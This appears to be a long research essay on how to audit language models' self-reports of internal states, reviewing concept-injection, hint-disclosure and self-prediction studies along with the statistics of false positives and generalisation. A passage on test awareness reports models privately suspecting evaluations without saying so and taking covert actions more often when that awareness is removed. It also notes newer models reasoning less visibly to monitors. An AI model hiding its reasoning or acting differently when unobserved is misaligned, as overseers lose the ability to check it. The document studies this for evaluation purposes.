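The choice of layer may also explain an apparent contradiction. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports 400 planted trials on the same Llama model, with no successes by Lindsey's criteria. It suggests that the ability may come from the way Anthropic trains Claude. But the trials planted concepts only at layers 70 to 100, and Lederman and Mahowald found the model's lowest detection rate at layer 70 and its lowest naming rate, 0.7%, at layer 80. At that rate, 400 independent trials would produce only about three successes, and these trials were not independent because they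 used just two concepts. The post describes the small number of concepts as a weakness. The trials also used a compressed version of the model.

Researchers who try many layers and report only the best one will usually overstate its success rate. If a model's true success rate is 15% at each of ten layers, and researchers test each layer with 50 trials, the best of the ten will typically show about 23% by chance. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of concepts and measuring the rate on another. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did so, and Gemma's success rate was 38% on the 50 concepts they used to choose the layer and strength, and 33% on the 100 they had held back. Lindsey reported 20% at the best layer and strength, without measuring the rate on a second set of words.

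#### How strongly to plant it

Published strengths are hard to compare because the same α can add patterns of very different sizes at different layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the raw concept patterns in Gemma-3-27B were about 20 times as large at layer 41 as at layer 21. They therefore set the strength as a fraction of the size of the activations. Gemma usually missed a pattern at 10% of that size, did best at 20%, and often failed to keep to the answer format at 40% or more.

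Stronger planting also changed what the model reported. When shown a blank grey image, Gemma reported seeing the planted object in none of the trials at 10% strength and in 51% at 40% strength. So an experimenter can't make a test easier just by increasing the strength.

### Wording the question

When Opus 4.1 wasn't told that someone might be injecting thoughts, it rarely showed awareness of the planted concept. It still often said that it was experiencing something unusual, on 42% of trials with a planted concept and 20% of trials without one. If half of all trials contained a concept, about a third of those reports would be wrong.

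Another explanation for the original result is that the planted pattern makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it gives the model a way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention the planted concept without claiming to detect anything, but it still reported the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

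Macar and colleagues tried seven prompt wordings on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Three, including the original and one that told the model to be cautious, produced no false positives and moderate detection rates in both models. Giving no explanation, or describing what an injected thought might feel like, produced more false positives and fewer detections. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

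The labels on the answers can also change how often a model reports a disturbance that isn't there. In their task that asked for the position of a disturbance or "none", Zou and colleagues tested each label format on 30 undisturbed prompts. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly named a position on one prompt when the positions were lettered A to J in order, and on 26 when they were numbered in a random order. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a particular wording and format as well as to a particular model.

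### Which replies to count

Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled and irrelevant replies, so their 53.9% is a share of usable replies, not of all the trials in which they planted a concept.

Excluding garbled replies can change the measured detection rate a lot. Suppose experimenters plant a concept in 1,000 trials, 600 replies are garbled, and the model reports the injection in 200 of the other 400. The rate is 50% of the usable replies but only 20% of all trials. If the model also noticed the injection in every garbled trial, the true rate would be 80%. The 50% figure is right for all trials only if the model noticed the concept equally often in garbled and coherent trials, and experimenters can't tell from a garbled reply whether it did.

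Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted malformed replies as failures, which gives the lowest success rate. That rate suits someone who can't use a garbled report. The best practice is to give the rate with malformed replies counted as failures, the rate with them left out, and the number left out.

Lederman and Mahowald tried nine strengths on Llama and also kept only the four at which the model gave at least some coherent replies at every layer and its detection rate reached 25% at the best layer. The second rule selects on the result, so Llama's 31.7% covers only strengths at which the model was already known to detect planted states.

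Tests that ask a model to name the planted concept need their own baseline. Qwen's usual wrong guess was "apple", and when Lederman and Mahowald simply told it to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. A test that planted "apple" would therefore score Qwen's default answer as a success. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", but that made up only 21% of its wrong guesses.

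Other evidence suggests that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are separate abilities. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the pattern before Qwen began to reply, it reported injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often at the later layers. Correct names also came after 15 to 43 words of the reply on average, compared with about 12 for wrong ones. Qwen may detect an anomaly, guess at the concept, and sometimes reach the right word because the pattern is still influencing its output. Auditors should report detection and naming rates separately.

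### What zero false positives can show

Lindsey found no false positives in 100 trials with nothing planted. Lederman and Mahowald found none in 50 such trials with Llama and none in 30 with Qwen. As with an audit that finds no missed answers, finding no false positives does not prove that their rate is zero.

If a model gives no false reports in *n* trials, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% standard is

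1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 3/*n* once *n* is more than about 30. That is about 3% for 100 trials, 6% for 50 and 10% for 30.

These limits matter because states of interest may be rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers contains the state, the model reports it in 20% of those answers, and its false-positive rate is 3%. In a million answers, the model will correctly flag 200 of the 1,000 that contain the state and wrongly flag about 30,000 of the others, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be right.

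The next table shows how low precision could be for a model with 20% recall and no false positives in testing.

| Trials with nothing planted | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Lowest precision if half of cases have the state | If 1 in 100 do | If 1 in 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 68% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 77% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 87% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% | 40% | 6% |
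| 15,000 | 0.02% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

The true precision could be much higher, since the real false-positive rate might be zero. But to show that most reports of a rare state are right, an auditor needs thousands of clean trials, which are easy to run because nobody has to plant anything. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran 972 with Gemma-3-27B and got three false reports, or 0.3%. Even at that rate, with a recall of 35%, only about one in ten of Gemma's reports would be right if one case in 1,000 contained the state.

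The formula also assumes that the test trials resemble the cases where the auditors want to use the result. Asking one question 100 times measures how much the model's answer to that question varies, but not how it answers other questions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-8B never reported an injected thought when they showed it a blank grey image. When they showed it pictures of 150 objects, with nothing planted, it reported one every time. Gemma-3-27B did almost the same under a reworded prompt, reporting an injected thought for 93% of the pictures. The thoughts it reported were associations with the object, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

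Clean trials should therefore vary as much as the cases the auditors care about and include some that might lead the model to make a false report.

### Checking that the report depends on the planted state

A model can answer a test correctly without using information about its own state if it can work out the answer from the text it was given. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same computation or less. Researchers can test this with an input-only baseline, a simple classifier that sees the text but not the model's later activations.

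*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies such baselines to two earlier studies. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a pattern in the model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label more. The model did better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the words' initial representations, before any processing by the model, and it did at least as well.

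The second study tested whether models could tell how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it. On one measure, Gemma-3-27B chose the correct level out of three in 48% of cases, while a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did so in 57%.

The auditors in the running example could make the same check. If a classifier that sees only the question can predict unstable answers as well as the model's "I am unsure" flags do, the flags may still be useful, but they are not evidence that the model has special knowledge of its own state.

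Concept injection passes this test automatically, which is a major advantage over other methods. The text is identical whether or not the experimenter has planted a concept, so a classifier that sees only the input can do no better than guessing.

#### Prompts that imitate an injection

Singh and colleagues raised a different objection to concept injection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only that something is unusual would get the same score as one that detects that its activations were altered.

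To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition. They left the activations alone, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They then asked the usual question about injected thoughts. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary clean trials and often did on planted ones. But they also reported injections on many gaslight trials.

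When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between a prompt change, an activation change and no change, the models still failed to tell them apart. Llama chose the activation change too often, and Qwen mostly chose "no change". Gemma-3-27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test does not show that a model monitors its own activations, but they do not conclude that models lack the ability.

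Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective if an internal change causes it and the model neither works it out from the text nor simply outputs the planted word. Their own task also requires the model to say where the change is, which it could not do from a general sense that something is odd. When they put the concept words into the prompt instead of planting patterns, the models rarely identified the right position.

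Lindsey has some evidence that models can tell a planted concept from the text they are given. He planted a concept in a model while it processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did better than chance at getting both right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B easily loses this ability. When they showed it a picture of another object, the share of trials in which it correctly reported the planted concept as a thought fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

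Part of this dispute is over which state the report should describe. On a gaslight trial, the model probably is preoccupied with the concept, because the prompt has told it to be. Its report is a false positive if the state under test is "a researcher altered my activations", but may be right if the state is "an unusual concept is prominent in my processing". Auditors have to choose between these definitions before they can score the trials, and the first is of little use outside a laboratory.

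#### Whether planting simply produces "yes"

Planting a concept might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and planting concepts did not increase the number of yes answers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got the same result on 100 questions with Gemma-3-27B.

In the forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan argues that this check is too weak. A model may be so sure that the Earth isn't flat that even a strong push towards "yes" leaves its answer unchanged. Sridharan instead measured how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed, in 14 open models. On average, planting a concept shifted this preference no more for questions about injected thoughts than for unrelated questions. But the shift for injected thoughts was much larger than for unrelated questions in some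 models, such as a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and much smaller in others, such as Qwen-32B.

Sridharan also planted one concept and asked about another, for example planting "masquerades" and asking whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer yes when the concepts matched. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection without identifying its content.

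His explanation is that planting a state weakens any strong preference, so a firm "yes" or "no" drifts towards the opposite answer. Lederman and Mahowald's results conflict with this, since planting lowered their models' internal preference for "yes" on questions with an obvious "no" answer. But they did find some false reports. At Qwen's best layer and the highest strength, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and said yes to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting injected thoughts at the same layer.

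Macar and colleagues found another reason to doubt that a simple push towards "yes" explains everything. If it did, adding a pattern and its exact opposite could not both produce a yes. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and planted the difference between the two concepts in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times.

The simplest safeguard is to plant the same state, ask several kinds of question, and report how the results differ. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this to test whether models could name a planted concept. They asked either about injected thoughts or, without mentioning them, for the first word that came to mind. Gemma-3-27B named the concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts and 3.3% when asked for the first word, so the planted pattern's tendency to make the model say the word explains little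 of its success. A larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-35B, named the concept in only 6.0% of trials when asked about injected thoughts and 10.7% when asked for the first word, so its correct reports are no evidence of introspection.

### Planting hints in the prompt

Researchers can also plant an influence in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that a particular answer was right, and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint.

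"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) added hints suggesting an answer to models' prompts and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. It counted only the cases in which the model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the suggested answer with it, because in other cases the hint may not have influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the counted cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both are early 2025 models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

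An example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose experimenters add a hint to 1,000 questions with four options each, suggesting an answer the model did not give before. The model switches to the suggested answer on 240 questions and mentions the hint on 60 of those, so recall is 60 out of 240, or 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 6%, which is too low because most of the hints had no effect. If the experimenters instead counted silence as correct on the 760 questions where the hint had no effect, the model's accuracy would be 82%.

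Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the hint doesn't cause every switch. Suppose that on 40 questions the model switched to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the suggested one. That is about 20 switches per option, so about 20 of the switches to the suggested option were probably chance too, which leaves 220 that the hint caused. Chen and colleagues corrected for chance switches. In the example, the correction raises recall from 25% to 27%, if the model mentioned the hint only when the hint had an effect.

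Counting only changed answers creates its own selection effect. A hint is most likely to change an answer the model was unsure of, so the counted cases are disproportionately difficult questions. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of their two sets of questions. Recall could therefore be higher for influences on easy questions, where a hint may only have strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway, but this method can't detect that kind of influence.

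Experimenters also need to count how often the model reports being influenced by a hint that made no difference. They can estimate this from the questions where the answer stayed the same, although an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the hint had no effect.

A hint is visible in the text, so the test fails the requirement that a classifier that sees only the input should do no better than guessing. An outsider who read a note saying "the answer is C" could guess that the model had followed it. The test is better suited to finding out whether a model discloses an influence than whether it has special access to that influence.

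### How planted states may differ from natural ones

Unlike most natural states, an injected concept has nothing to do with the conversation and appears suddenly, at a layer and strength that the experimenter chose because they work. A model that detects injections because they clash with the context may not detect natural thoughts that fit it.

The forum post *Response to introspective awareness research* argues that detecting an injected signal shows only that a model can detect anomalies, not that it has any awareness of its normal processing. Lindsey found that random patterns, which correspond to no known concept, had to be much stronger than concept patterns before Opus 4.1 noticed any. Even then it noticed only 9 of 100, so it does not react equally to every disturbance. But these tests do not show whether the model would report an ordinary thought, which is not a disturbance.

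Some evidence suggests that the mechanisms overlap. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report signals that arise in their own processing. They found that the components that detect anomalies also helped to produce these reports, and they suggest that the second mechanism may contain the first. The result may not hold for models without this training.

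One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If he planted the concept of bread in the activations before the word, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Planting the concept after the word did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations to decide what it intended, and it might do this without any planting. The experiment also shows that a planted state can produce a false report about an ordinary state, in this case Claude's intention.

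Planted concepts are also simpler than many states that auditors care about. Nearly all are single nouns, because researchers can extract a pattern for a noun by asking the model to talk about it. Uncertainty, or an intention to mislead, may not correspond to one fixed pattern at one layer. A model might report a planted concept such as "bread" accurately and those states inaccurately, or the reverse.

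Experimenters can make a planted state more natural by having the model produce it. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the pattern for aquariums appeared in their activations. But because the word was in the prompt, a model could report thinking about aquariums from the text alone. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text doesn't reveal the concept, but the state is artificial. Auditors who can run both tests should do so, and should be more confident in a model's reports if it does well on both.

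## Extending results to untested kinds of state, new settings and new models

A model that accurately reports both planted concepts and concepts a researcher told it to think about has passed tests on two kinds of state. Auditors usually want to draw broader conclusions, which may mean extending the result from planted states to ones that arise naturally, from states they can check to states nobody can check, from tests to ordinary use, or from the tested model to its successor.

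Drawing more cases from the original test doesn't support any of these steps, because cases of the new sort had no chance of selection.

### Why more trials do not help

Suppose auditors run 1,000 trials on each of five kinds of state: uncertainty, planted nouns, preferences, the influence of hints and suspicion of being tested. If the model passes on all five, the 5,000 trials give the auditors only five observations for judging whether it would pass on an untested kind of state.

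The formula for clean trials with no false positives also applies here. If a model passes on all *n* kinds tested, the largest share of kinds on which it could plausibly fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Kinds tested, all passed | Share of kinds that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the model failed on one kind out of five, the limit would rise from 45% to 66%.

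These limits are optimistic, because they assume that the auditors drew the kinds of state they tested at random from a complete list. No such list exists. Researchers test the states they can plant or read, and models may report those more accurately than the rest.

The same problem affects estimates of average accuracy. Let σ be the standard deviation of recall between kinds, and *w* the average variance of a single trial within a kind. With *K* kinds and *T* trials in total, the standard error of the average recall is

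√(σ²/*K* + *w*/*T*)

The table assumes that recall averages about 50% and that σ is 20 percentage points.

| Kinds | Trials per kind | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.2 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Running ten times as many trials on the same five kinds of state barely reduces the error, but spreading 1,000 trials over 25 kinds halves it.

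Predicting the result for one particular untested kind is harder still. If recall on five kinds averages 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual 95% range for a sixth kind is 80% plus or minus 2.78 × 20 × √(1 + 1/5), or 61 points, so recall could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. Testing 25 kinds would only raise the lower end to about 38%. The range is narrow only if the model does about equally well on every kind. With a standard deviation of 5 points, five kinds would give a range of 65% to 95%.

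Auditors also have to decide what counts as one kind of state. Macar and colleagues' 500 planted concepts provide 500 observations about planted nouns, but arguably only one about kinds of state. Auditors should group the states before they see any results, so that they can't split one success into several. If they can't decide between two groupings, the one with fewer kinds is safer.

### Holding out whole kinds of state

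Researchers can test whether accuracy carries over to a new kind of state. They use some kinds to choose the question wording, the layer and any training, then test the model on a kind they didn't use. With five kinds, they can do this five times, leaving out a different one each time.

Suppose a model scores 75%, 72%, 70%, 30% and 10% on five held-out kinds of state. The average is 51%, but the model does reasonably well on three kinds and badly on two, so researchers should report all five scores.

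Researchers should hold out similar kinds of state together when testing generalisation. Martorell and Bianchi found that models' ratings of their happiness and interest tend to rise and fall together, so success on one after tuning on the other would be little evidence that a method generalises. Researchers can test on a held-out kind only once. If they see a poor result, change the prompt and try again, they have started tuning on that kind.

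### From states we can check to states we cannot

Nobody has an independent measure of whether a model feels pain or wants something. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes first training a model to answer many questions about itself whose answers researchers know, such as whether it can do a certain task or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. Researchers would leave whole categories of these questions out of training. If the model also answered those correctly, especially ones quite unlike its training questions, they would ask it about pain, desire and consciousness.

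If the model learns to apply concepts such as "uncertainty" to itself, it might also learn to apply "desire" to itself, since it already knows from human writing what the word means.

The model could also repeat what people write about their feelings. To measure this, Perez and Long would train a control model on similar questions that need no introspection, for example about average scores in an exam rather than the model's own. They would then compare the odds that each model claims to have the state. If the first model claims to have desires 30% of the time and the control does so 10%, the odds are 3/7 and 1/9, a ratio of 3.9. A ratio above 1 would show that introspective training had made the claim more likely, but not that the claim was true.

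Perez and Long say they aren't confident the method will work. Holding out categories gives some evidence, but even if the model succeeded on all four held-out categories, it could still fail on up to about 53% of categories overall. The researchers can also never hold out and score the category they care about most.

#### Evidence that training carries over

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the invented-character experiment that Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, without showing it the random weights, from −100 to 100, that each character gave to five features, such as the size and ceiling height of a flat.

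The researchers estimated, from the model's later choices, the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report those weights. The two sets correlated at 0.54. The original GPT-4o, without this training, gave weights that correlated with the trained model's at only 0.10, so general knowledge about what people like explains little of the result.

They then trained the model to report the weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, where the correlation rose to 0.74. More surprisingly, its reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught it, where it chose according to its own idea of what someone like Jean Valjean would want. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, so the reported weights explained 50% of the variation in the actual ones instead of 21%. GPT-4o mini improved by a similar amount.

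Training on planted preferences therefore improved reports of natural ones. However, natural preferences are easier for an outsider to guess because, for example, most people want a larger flat. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that models use common sense both to choose and to describe their choices. If so, some of the gain might come from describing common sense better. All the reports were about the same kind of state, and Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the training helps with quite different internal processes.

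#### Evidence that it does not

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character, without first writing the answer. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of prompts not used in training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

"Looking Inward" tested whether models need special knowledge of themselves to predict their own behaviour by training other models on the same facts about that behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time after the same training. So Llama seems to have used information about itself that the training examples did not contain.

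But the researchers tested the models on new prompts about the same properties used in training. When they tried other properties and tests, most of the benefit disappeared. Models predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. On separate tests of models' self-knowledge, the trained models improved on a task that resembled their training but not consistently on the others. They were also no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

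The table shows what changed between training and testing in each experiment. The first two results are correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues, trained preferences | Kind of state, and how the model acquired it | Characters | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| Plunkett and colleagues, natural preferences | Kind of state | Characters, and how the model acquired its preferences | 0.46 to 0.71 |
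| Binder and colleagues, held-out prompts | Properties to predict | Sets of prompts | 33% to 49% |
| Binder and colleagues, other self-knowledge tests | Little | Kind of question | No consistent improvement |

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked about a property of its own answer may work out its next word internally and then work out the property from that word. A model could do this for a one-word answer but not for a whole film review. If they are right, their result should extend to other short answers but not to long ones, whatever the subject. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be able to work out more before they write.

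In the forum essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a sceptic argues that we should expect models that can report one kind of internal state to fail on others, because each state might need its own mechanism to make it reportable. An animal that evolved to tell day from night would not gain colour vision as a result. Similarly, a model trained to notice when its activations at one word exactly copied those at the previous word would probably become very good at this. But there is no clear reason why it would then be able to report its moods, since attention heads that learned to extract one sort of information would not automatically extract another.

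The sceptic accepts that human introspection is more unified, perhaps because it can draw on whatever enters a shared workspace. Claude's J-space, the small set of activations that Gurnee and colleagues found to supply most of its reports, might play a similar role. If so, accurate reports of one state in the J-space would be some evidence that Claude reports other states there accurately, but would not be evidence about its reports of states outside it.

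Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises the separate objection that language models have no lasting self to introspect, but this doesn't affect whether their reports are accurate.

### From planted states to natural ones

Few experiments have tested whether models can report natural internal states. Geiping (2026) finds in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that researchers had planted the internal states in earlier studies where models learned to report them, while studies of natural states asked about behaviour that an outsider could also observe.

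Geiping trained open models to answer questions with definite answers about their natural internal states. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A researcher can ask which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat" and look up the answer in a record of the computation. The answer isn't in the text, and a random guess among 256 experts would be right 0.4% of the time. Geiping also asked which word the model had expected next and how uncertain it had been.

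The training used labels from the model's current states, because training changes a model and a label recorded earlier may describe a state that no longer occurs. The model could then match that label only by guessing from the text. Geiping reports that the models learned to answer questions about their states and to generalise, without losing other abilities.

This is good evidence that models can learn to report some natural states. It doesn't show that models without the training can do so, or that the ability extends to states such as desire. Geiping points out that most of Perez and Long's training questions have answers that researchers can look up, while their final questions are about states that may not exist independently of the model's reflection on them. Perez and Long's proposal therefore depends on accuracy generalising from one kind of question to a very different one.

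To learn how well tests on planted states predict a model's accuracy on natural ones, auditors need states they can study in both forms. For uncertainty, they could compare answers that are naturally unstable with answers they have made unstable by altering the activations. If recall is 60% for the planted version and 20% for the natural one, they should not assume that a model that reports other planted states will report their natural versions equally well.

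### From tests to ordinary use

The mix of cases usually differs between a test and ordinary use. If the test covers every setting that matters, auditors can correct for this by weighting the results:

recall in use = sum over settings of (share of the states that arise in that setting) × (recall in that setting)

Suppose recall is 90% on coding tasks and 40% in open conversation. If half of the states in the test came from each, overall recall is 65%. If 10% of the states in ordinary use arise during coding and the rest in open conversation, recall in use is 45%. Each setting is weighted by its share of the states rather than its share of the conversations, because a setting with many conversations may produce few states.

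Weighting can't correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a tool that describes a model's activations in words. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this suspicion. In one staged scenario, Opus 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It did not mention that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context". Anthropic found far fewer signs of suspicion in ordinary conversations.

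A model that suspects a test might report its states more carefully than usual. Let *R* be recall in the test, and *r* the share of the tested states during which the model suspected a test. In the worst case, it reported all of those states, so its recall when it suspected nothing is at least

(*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

| Share of tested states with suspicion | Lowest recall without suspicion, if recall in the test is 80% |
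|---|---|
| 5% | 79% |
| 26% | 73% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% |

A little suspicion can't distort the result much, but frequent suspicion can make it nearly useless as a guide to ordinary use.

Researchers can also alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The Decoder describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took covert actions more often after researchers removed signs of test awareness from their written reasoning, and less often after they added such signs. Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with blackmail when they suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake". Auditors could compare a model's self-reports with and without this suspicion. Suppressing a pattern may have side effects, though, so they should also draw some test cases from real conversations, where suspicion is rare.

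### From one model to its successor

Developers often replace a model within months, so people may rely on results from a version that is no longer in use. Atkinson and colleagues found that how accurately models report their own preferences can vary greatly, even between similar models. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to make choices for invented characters. All five learned to make the intended choices about equally well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the preference weights they reported ended up negatively correlated with those they used.

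Small changes in training also affected how well models reported their preferences. The 14-billion-parameter version couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. In Gemma 4, another model family, only runs of the 31-billion-parameter version combined strong choices with accurate reports. Other runs made equally good choices but reported them poorly, so an auditor who tested only the choices would have missed the difference.

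In one experiment, a model's predictions of its own behaviour partly kept up with a change in that behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, then altered its behaviour with 1,000 examples from another model. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

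Larger models may report their states better, but they may also do more reasoning that they never write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So an audit of how much an older model disclosed in its written reasoning is likely to overstate how much its successor discloses.

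The safest approach is to rerun the same tests on each new version of a model, with enough cases to detect a decline. Suppose recall on planted states falls from 80% to 65%. With 50 cases per version, auditors testing at the usual 95% confidence level would miss the drop about 60% of the time. With 200 cases per version, they would miss it about 7% of the time.

### Arguing from a shared mechanism

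Counting the kinds of state that a model reports accurately rarely gives a confident prediction about one untested state. The alternative is to find out why the model's reports are accurate on the tested states and whether the same cause applies to the untested one. Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride similarly relied on what chemists already knew about crystals.

Scientists who study human consciousness face a similar problem, since nobody else can observe a person's experience directly. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) discusses a 2023 argument by the philosopher Matthias Michel that scientists can still detect mistaken reports. Michel thinks they don't need a perfect measure, because two imperfect measures can expose each other's errors. For example, people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sensations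 of hot and cold, but later used thermometers to correct those sensations. For consciousness, the two measures are what people say they experience and how well they detect a stimulus.

Mckilliam agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks he leaves two worries unanswered. If we trust the detection tests only because they agreed with people's reports, it is unclear how we could use them to overrule those reports. And when the two disagree, choosing between them seems arbitrary. People with blindsight, for instance, can locate objects they say they can't see, and scientists disagree about whether to believe their reports.

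Mckilliam's answer is natural-kind reasoning, which means repeatedly looking for the best explanation of a regularity in nature. Scientists start with people's reports as a fallible guide. They look for behaviour and bodily responses that accompany the reports so regularly that a common cause is the best explanation. When a report conflicts with the other evidence, they ask which explanation of the conflict best fits the rest of the evidence.

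Mckilliam's main example is the vividness of mental images. When each eye sees a different pattern, people see the two alternately, and imagining one of them beforehand makes them more likely to see it first. Frightening stories make most people's skin conduct electricity better, and their pupils respond to the brightness of objects they imagine. People who say they have no mental images show little or none of these effects. This suggests that one process causes both the images and the bodily effects.

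Someone might report vivid images but show none of the three effects. The experiments might be faulty, or the effects might not depend on images, though in that case the pattern in everyone else would need another explanation. If scientists can find no fault, the best explanation is that the person is mistaken. Someone who reports no images but shows all three effects is harder to interpret, because they might be mistaken or might have unconscious images. Mckilliam says that unconscious imagery would imply a third group of people, which scientists could look for. Some of the evidence is also mixed, since one study found that people who reported weak imagery performed normally at rotating shapes in their minds.

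Auditors could reason in the same way about a model's uncertainty, using its reports, its repeated answers and its activations. But this requires the different kinds of evidence to agree closely, and so far they agree only loosely in models. For example, Gani and colleagues' three measures of confidence disagreed.

#### Testing for a shared mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a common cause inside the model when they compared their 32 pairs of accurate and inaccurate models. Each pair was a later and an earlier version of Qwen3-32B, both with a small add-on that taught them the same new character's preferences. The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the model's choices and to its reports.

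In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both reports and choices were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 still mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. This suggests that the inaccurate models stored the preferences too late for the parts that produce reports to use them. The results also show that finding the same components behind two kinds of report isn't enough, because both groups of models produced reports in the same place. Researchers also have to show that those components drive the behaviour the report describes.

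To check the estimates, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

The method compares patterns of influence and doesn't use the content of the report, so in principle researchers could apply it to a report that nobody can check. But it separates groups of models better than individual ones, because the similarity scores overlap. The accurate models averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the inaccurate models averaged 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.2 would pass about 70% of the accurate models and 12% of the inaccurate ones. Within a single model, similarity only weakly predicted which characters'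 preferences the model would report accurately (a correlation of 0.197).

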